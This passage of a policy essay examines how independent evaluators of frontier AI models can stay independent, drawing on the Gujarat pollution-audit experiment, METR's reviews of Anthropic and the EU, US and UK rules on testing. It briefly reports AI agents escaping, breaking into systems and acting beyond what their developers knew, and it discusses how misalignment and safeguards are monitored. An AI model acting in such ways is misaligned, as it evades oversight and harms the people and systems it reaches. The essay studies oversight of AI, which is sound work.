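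Older industries offer better evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies being rated. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also cites psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, which is a concern for any evaluator who plans to spend months in a developer's office.

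### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they chose and paid themselves. Auditors needed new certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. This was less than a proper audit cost, so some auditors were probably reporting pollution levels they had never measured.

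The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put 233 of them into a new system at random, according to 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the research. The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new system changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor picked at random.
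- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of real measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made surprise visits to repeat some of the measurements, and auditors knew that each one had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very low figure would have attracted attention. The new system cut these false readings by 80%, to about 6% of all readings. The old system's auditors also understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The new system reduced this understatement by 50% to 70%.

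Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement seems to have come from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

### How far the result applies to AI

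Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The frontier AI sector has adopted some parts of their reform but not others.

| Part of the reform | Gujarat's new system | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Random assignment | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | A central fund | Donors for METR, taxpayers for AISI and CAISI, Anthropic for Accenture |
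| Who checks the evaluator's work | An independent agency, by surprise | Nobody routinely |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation |

Free testing removes only part of the evaluators' conflict of interest. METR and AISI don't depend on developers for income, but they still need access, which a developer can withhold much as a Gujarat plant could take its money to another auditor.

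Random assignment would be more useful, but it probably needs legal backing. A Gujarat plant that refused to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, whereas a frontier developer that disliked the evaluator it had drawn could simply refuse the test. Qualified evaluators are also few and specialised, so a lottery for a biology question might have only two or three experts to draw from.

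Kalkar and colleagues consider how a shared fund could pay for evaluations without burdening taxpayers. They point out that an evaluator paid by a developer has a conflict of interest, while one that works by invitation still works on the developer's terms. A fund would remove this conflict, but the developer would still set the terms. The fund might not achieve much alone, since the Gujarat researchers introduced all their changes together and couldn't tell how much each one contributed.

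The surprise checks are the hardest part to copy. A second team can return to the same chimney a couple of weeks later and repeat the measurement. But Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. If two evaluators disagree about that, both may be honest, and nobody knows which of them deserves the bonus. Checks would work better for safeguards, since a second team can easily test whether a jailbreak works on the same version of a model.

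The strongest lesson for AI is that an auditor's honesty depends on its arrangement with the company it audits, as well as on its own principles. METR's staff may be unusually principled, but a system that relies on that would be fragile, especially as more firms enter the business.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's recent work is the best evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

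They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made some minor changes in response to the company's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

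Anthropic had announced METR's employee-like access only five days earlier, and the criticism didn't end that access. On 5 November, METR followed up with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to NDTV, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's research was speeding up. Later that month, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, although METR researchers had helped to expose the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack.

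METR was also open about how it revised an earlier criticism of Anthropic. After publishing its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May, METR updated it to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers could judge whether it had backed down.

A reputation for candour can even help an evaluator win access, because a tester that approved of everything would reassure nobody. But METR has not yet faced the hardest test, which is telling a developer that a finished model is too dangerous to release. METR agreed in both of its autumn reviews that the risk was low. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares that autumn and had just promised the public more outside scrutiny, so dropping METR would have been embarrassing. It may be less embarrassing in a quieter year.

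### The borrowed seal of approval

Other evidence also suggests that developers use evaluators' credibility to support their own. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that lists its testers without their results. According to CNA, AI companies present outside evaluators as a guardrail that would let them develop the technology safely without slowing it down. Companies that do this are using the evaluators' involvement as an argument for continuing development, whatever the evaluators eventually find.

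A critical review can still help a developer. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up the October review as "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate, but a company could quote only its last four words. A hurried reader would then miss that METR considered the evidence poor and attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities.

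Cotra thinks people talk too much about evaluators "verifying" and "auditing" when the science isn't ready. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. They publish scores on alignment tests, but a good score may only mean that training made the model good at that kind of test. She argues that the evidence should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from an evaluator's private judgement. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research fell short of this because Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

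Evaluators can make their names harder to misuse. A contract could require the developer to link to the full report wherever it mentions the test, and could let the evaluator publicly correct misleading quotations. Evaluators could also put the main limitation in the same sentence as the conclusion. For example, "the risk was low because the model was weak" is much harder to use as an advertisement than "the risk was low".

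### Tests that need no permission

Evaluators are most independent when they don't need anything from the developer. CAISI was in that position when it tested the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Their developers couldn't shorten the tests, substitute a weaker version of the model or redact the findings, and they had no future access to offer CAISI in return for a more favorable report.

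Although CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, it has other reasons to be biased. It has a mandate to promote American AI, and its superiors at the Commerce Department would probably welcome a finding that a Chinese model is weak or unsafe. But other testers can repeat its work on the same weights. If CAISI publishes its methods and applies them to comparable American models, sceptics can check whether it has been fair.

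Private evaluators can also build a reputation without inside access. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity. It worked with the research group Epoch AI to create MirrorCode, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take humans weeks.

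Work of this kind can't reveal what a company's unreleased models can do or whether its internal monitoring works, but it gives an evaluator something to show donors if a developer denies it access. An evaluator that wants to stay independent should probably devote a good part of its work to projects that don't require any developer's permission.

### Whom an evaluator has to satisfy

Even an evaluator free of these pressures would need to show why anyone should accept its judgement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies criteria from political theory to six ways of governing AI, including AISI's testing. To be legitimate, a body must justify its decisions with reasons that the people affected can understand and could reasonably accept. To hold a company accountable, somebody must be able to see what it does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. The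 paper's ratings of the six approaches are one researcher's judgements, but the criteria are useful. AISI sees a good deal of what developers do and can ask them questions, but it can't impose consequences.

Developers, governments, scientists and the public expect conflicting things from an evaluator. Developers want their secrets kept and their side heard, while scientists want the data so that they can check the conclusion. Anthropic's answer is to show evaluators what it can't publish and have them report evidence and "reasoned conclusions" to everyone else. This is reasonable when the secret is a dangerous biological recipe, but less satisfying when it is commercial, because other scientists then have to trust an evaluator such as METR as they once had to trust Anthropic.

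Governments can also conflict with scientists. Governments want early warning of new threats and sometimes have good reason to keep the warning to themselves. But a government that publishes nothing can't expect other experts to find mistakes in its tests.

A harder question is who should decide which risks to examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures, since otherwise they might only confirm what a company has chosen to show them. Kalkar and colleagues think that lawmakers should decide which systems need independent checks, and that evaluators shouldn't decide which risks call for regulation. METR chose to study loss of control, and its donors support that choice, but the public had no vote on it, and someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program might have chosen a different risk.

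Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of Americans said they would trust independent experts to develop guardrails for AI. The survey doesn't show which harms those experts should look at first.

The two positions can be reconciled by having legislators choose which risks to test for, while evaluators choose the methods and write the conclusions. Developers need much less influence than they have now. Brundage and colleagues would give developers a formal chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. They would also let confidential reports go to company boards and sometimes to regulators.

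Somebody would still have to check the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation for poor work, read the evidence the public can't see, and repeat a sample of the tests without warning, as the independent agency did in Gujarat.

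## What evaluators can do when a developer refuses or ignores them

Even if an evaluator has good methods and honest staff, a developer may refuse to let it test a model, or may read its findings and launch the model anyway. A sanction is any penalty that the evaluator or a government can then impose on the developer. Evaluators can impose only the weaker sanctions themselves.

| Sanction, weakest first | Who can use it | Known use | Cost to the user |
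|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Any evaluator with access | Routine | Staff time |
| Critical report | An evaluator whose contract lets it publish | METR on Anthropic, 2026 | Perhaps future access |
| Public naming | Anyone | Campaigners and MPs on Google, 2025 | Little for campaigners, goodwill for an evaluator |
| Ending the relationship | Any evaluator | No public case | The evaluator's own access |
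| Referral to a legislature or regulator | Evaluators, company staff, the public | No public case by an evaluator | Developers' trust, and possibly a breach of contract |
| Fine | European Commission, some US states | None known for refusing a test | Years of legal work, diplomatic friction |
| Block on release | European Commission, US government | US export controls, June 2026 | Harm to customers, diplomatic conflict |

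### Private advice and critical reports

Private advice works well when the developer also wants the problem fixed, as OpenAI did when CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It works less well when the remedy is to postpone a launch. Executives with a release date to meet may overrule the engineers who receive the advice, even if the engineers agree with it.

An evaluator can take its advice to a more senior body. Charnock and colleagues suggest bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which are supposed to put safety ahead of the next launch. This carries little risk for the evaluator if the contract provides for it. Without such a clause, the staff it bypassed may be less helpful next time.

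An evaluator can add outside pressure by publishing a critical report. METR called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment "far from adequate" in October 2026 and kept its access. But an evaluator needs access to write such a report, so if a developer refuses the test, the evaluator can publish only the refusal.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what naming a developer publicly can achieve. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI's case against the company.

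Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 3 April, a Google product director said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would come with the full launch. TIME reported that Google had by then offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions. When Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI had tested the model, Google didn't answer.

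Google published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days after the release. A longer version, published on 28 April, mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any.

On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. They also asked for safety reports on a fixed timetable, the names of all outside testers, and the dates of their tests.

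Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI". It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as other testers. It also revealed that it had given AISI the model only after the March release.

Google could partly defend itself because the Seoul text didn't require a government test before launch or set a deadline for explaining who had tested a model. But calling the release "experimental" was a poor excuse, since the label doesn't reduce the harm a flaw in the model can do. Google also took five months to answer a simple question about AISI. The parliamentarians were right that Google had defeated the purpose of its promise, though it had arguably kept to the wording.

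The campaign got Google to disclose when AISI received the model, which AISI had not made public. Google's behaviour also improved afterwards. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside testers of Gemini 3, and it had given AISI early access to that model. The letter may have helped, but the company had worked with AISI since 2024 and might have taken these steps anyway.

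xAI had done worse than Google. TIME noted that it had still published no safety report for Grok 4, and that OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool had also come 22 days late. PauseAI's UK director said the group focused on Google because its AI lab is in London. Public naming therefore tends to affect companies that are nearby and care what British politicians think of them, while a company that ignores reporters' questions has less to fear from it.

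AISI has more to lose than PauseAI from naming a company, because it needs access to that company's next model. It could reduce that risk by publishing the same few facts about every major release: whether it received the model, which version, and how many days before launch. No company could then complain of being singled out, and readers would see where access fell short. The government would first have to drop its policy of giving no running commentary on access.

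### Why threats to leave are weak

An evaluator could also refuse to work with a developer that gives it too little time or access. Suppose AISI values a thorough test at 10, a rushed three-day test at 4 and no test at 0. The developer gains 3 in free advice and good publicity from either test. It loses 5 in delay and exposed secrets from a thorough test, and 1 from a rushed one.

| Outcome | Value to AISI | Value to the developer |
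|---|---|---|
| Thorough test | 10 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Rushed test | 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| No test | 0 | 0 |

The developer offers a rushed test. If AISI threatens to leave unless it gets a thorough one, the developer has good reason to doubt the threat, because AISI would give up a payoff of 4 and get nothing in return. Even if the developer believed the threat, it would choose no test over a thorough one, since its payoff is 0 with no test and −2 with a thorough one.

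Suppose a test is worth 8 to the developer, perhaps because a law or a large customer requires one. A thorough test is then worth 8 − 5 = 3, so the developer would agree to one if it believed AISI's threat. AISI could make the threat believable by carrying it out once. AISI would lose 4 on that model but gain 6 on every later one if the developer then agreed to thorough tests.

At present a developer can often replace an evaluator that leaves. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI but had three private firms test its safeguards. Evaluators could make this harder by agreeing on minimum terms. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has already set out some minimum conditions for embedded assessments. If all its members turned down work that fell short of those conditions, a developer would have fewer evaluators to choose from. But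 a new firm could still build a business on accepting worse terms, so this works best if a law or a buyer also decides which evaluators are acceptable.

### Referral to a legislature or regulator

An evaluator that can't persuade a company can report it to someone with more power. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential whistleblower tool for people "working with" model providers, a group that could plausibly include outside evaluators. A California law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but the law's whistleblower protections are for certain employees of the developer.

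Confidentiality is the main obstacle to reporting. An evaluator that has signed a contract may not know whether it can lawfully report what it saw, and other developers may hesitate to invite an evaluator that has reported a client. A contract that lists the findings an evaluator must report would reduce both problems. A developer that had agreed to those terms would have little reason to call a report a betrayal.

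Reporting a developer to a legislature is less effective if the legislature can only ask questions, because companies can refuse it more easily than they can refuse a regulator with the power to fine them. When a British committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report on its research, the company refused.

### European law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give these evaluators adequate access, for example to chains of thought and to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

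The rule has two exceptions. A company needs no outside evaluator if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after "reasonable efforts". The second exception could undermine a boycott. If every good evaluator rejected a developer's terms, the developer might claim it had tried and found nobody. The AI Office could prevent this by deciding that an offer of three days and no right to publish isn't a reasonable effort.

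Signing the code has a legal benefit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a company following the code complies with the Act, which reduces the company's paperwork and uncertainty. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The company must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance another way.

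It is unclear whether Meta must use outside evaluators. The code requires them, but the Act requires evaluations without clearly specifying who should do them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, called the use of outside experts to test very capable models an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If a court disagreed with her, a developer could also avoid outside testing by refusing to sign the code. Meta does use outside testers for at least some of its models, so its refusal to sign doesn't show that it rejects testing.

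The AI Office began using its powers within weeks of getting them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and reports that one set of questions covered independent external evaluations. In early November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about break-ins by their agents.

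Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it has exemptions for research and the break-ins happened during internal or outside tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

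### American and British law

No US state requires a developer to give a government its model before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. A developer that used none can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework, as well as reports of serious incidents within 72 hours.

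Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from 2028 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The auditor will check whether the company meets the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That should expose a company that ignores its own framework, but an auditor may find less to criticize in a company that follows a weak one.

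California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators that meet its standards for expertise and independence. It doesn't require developers to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five such organisations. These laws could produce trustworthy auditors before anyone has to use them, which is a sensible order if a later law creates demand for them.

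Congress has several proposals before it. Kalkar and colleagues describe two:

- The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would have organisations licensed through the Commerce Department assess large developers every six months.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license most of the organisations that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk.

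Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a tougher bill in September 2025. It would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Public opinion isn't the main obstacle to such bills, since 86% of Americans in a poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed.

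British politicians have been promising a law since 2024. Peter Kyle said during that year's election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, according to TIME. By February 2025, the press was reporting that the law was delayed as ministers tried to align with the Trump administration. That June, an MP asked about compulsory pre-deployment testing, and in July the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government would bring forward AI legislation. Narayan's answer to a similar question in October didn't mention a bill, and AISI still has no legal recourse when a developer refuses.

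### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred promises to laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

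The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. The companies also promised to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. According to CNA (2026), they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day.

Companies face no penalty for breaking these promises. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December, give it little access and still meet the hiring deadline. The announcement also doesn't require the company to publish what the auditor finds.

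The dates make it easier to name companies publicly. In January, reporters can ask six companies who their auditors are, and a company without one will have trouble explaining why. They would find it much harder to learn whether an auditor had seen enough to do its job.

### How large a fine would have to be

A fine deters a company if *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of being fined, *F* is the size of the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. This condition leaves out conscience and reputation, which matter to many executives, but it shows how far a fine alone can deter a company.

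Maximum fines vary widely by jurisdiction. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's final law allows fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, down from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature originally approved. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing it access to a model for an evaluation or for breaking the Act's other rules.

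A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $1 million in about ten minutes and 3% of its annual revenue in about eleven days. Suppose its new model will raise sales by 5%, or $2.5 billion a year, and a proper test would delay the launch by three weeks. Skipping the test would then bring in about $144 million in additional sales.

| Fine | Size | Time to earn it | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
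|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 10 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| EU maximum | $1.5 billion | 11 days | About 10% |
| EU maximum, if sales tripled in the past year | $500 million | 4 days | About 29% |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $150 million | 1 day | About 96% |

The fourth row matters because the EU bases its fines on revenue from the previous financial year. If a company's sales have tripled since then, the maximum fine is only about 1% of its current revenue. The last row reflects the Commission's duty to keep fines proportionate, so a first offender might pay far less than the maximum.

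The example treats all the extra sales as gain. If only half of them were profit, *G* would be $72 million and the chances in the table would halve. California's fine would still be far too small, even if the state proved 50 violations. The minimum daily fine in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would total $21 million over three weeks, also too little by itself.

American state fines therefore work mainly by making a violation official. A lawsuit by an attorney general brings bad publicity and may force a company to hand over documents, and both could cost it more than $1 million. The EU's fines are large enough to deter developers on their own, but only if developers think the Commission will impose them. It has not yet fined anyone for refusing to let it evaluate a frontier model.

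### Blocking a release

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A spokesman reminded companies of this on 11 September 2026, after the OpenAI incidents, saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

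A recall could cost a developer more than any fine. If the company in the example made a fifth of its sales in Europe, withdrawing all its models there would cost it about $830 million a month until it complied. But Article 101 punishes defying a recall with the same 3% fine, and $1.5 billion is less than the company would lose by leaving Europe for two months. Still, the company could hardly count on the fine being its only loss, since continued defiance would invite further action and frighten its European customers.

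Removing a model from the market would hurt European businesses as well as the developer, so the Commission is likely to try everything else first. A group of civil society organisations and researchers has urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The US is the only government known to have forced a leading American developer to take a frontier model offline, which it did in June 2026 by using export controls against Anthropic. Those controls weren't designed to penalize developers for refusing a test, and AISI and CAISI had both tested the models concerned.

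### The case against stronger powers

The science of evaluation may be too immature to support severe penalties. Bommasani and colleagues say that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, and AISI got opposite results on its Cooling Tower range from two versions of Mythos Preview. If a regulator had banned models above some level of hacking ability, the choice of version, tool or token limit could have decided whether a company could sell its model. Wrongly failing a model would also deprive defenders of its help.

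Stronger powers could make developers less candid. OpenAI gave AISI early prototypes of its biological safeguards, knowing they would have flaws. If each flaw could lead to a fine, it would have had reason to wait for a more polished version. A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee full information. In the EU, developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said they had done so. But she also told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing.

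One remedy is for AISI to keep giving developers private advice while another body handles penalties. American pilots can similarly report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons with the aviation regulator. AISI would still need to pass on sufficiently serious dangers.

The hardest objection to answer is that a government that can stop a release can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or help a rival. Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could worsen relations. The accusation may be unfair, but a European regulator with power over American companies will always face it. Americans have reason to worry about their own government too, as the June export controls showed.

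Developers have some procedural protection. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This process is slow, and a dangerous model could do harm in the meantime, so regulators might need an emergency power that expires quickly unless a judge renews it.

These objections apply much more strongly to penalties for bad results than to penalties for refusing a test. To ban a model, a regulator has to show that the model is too dangerous, which experts may dispute. To fine a developer for refusing access, it only has to show that it made a lawful request and the developer said no. A large fine for refusal, combined with a public record of who tested each model and for how long, would give evaluators most of what they can now only request. Legislators could later add powers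 to block releases for the few dangers that tests can measure reliably.
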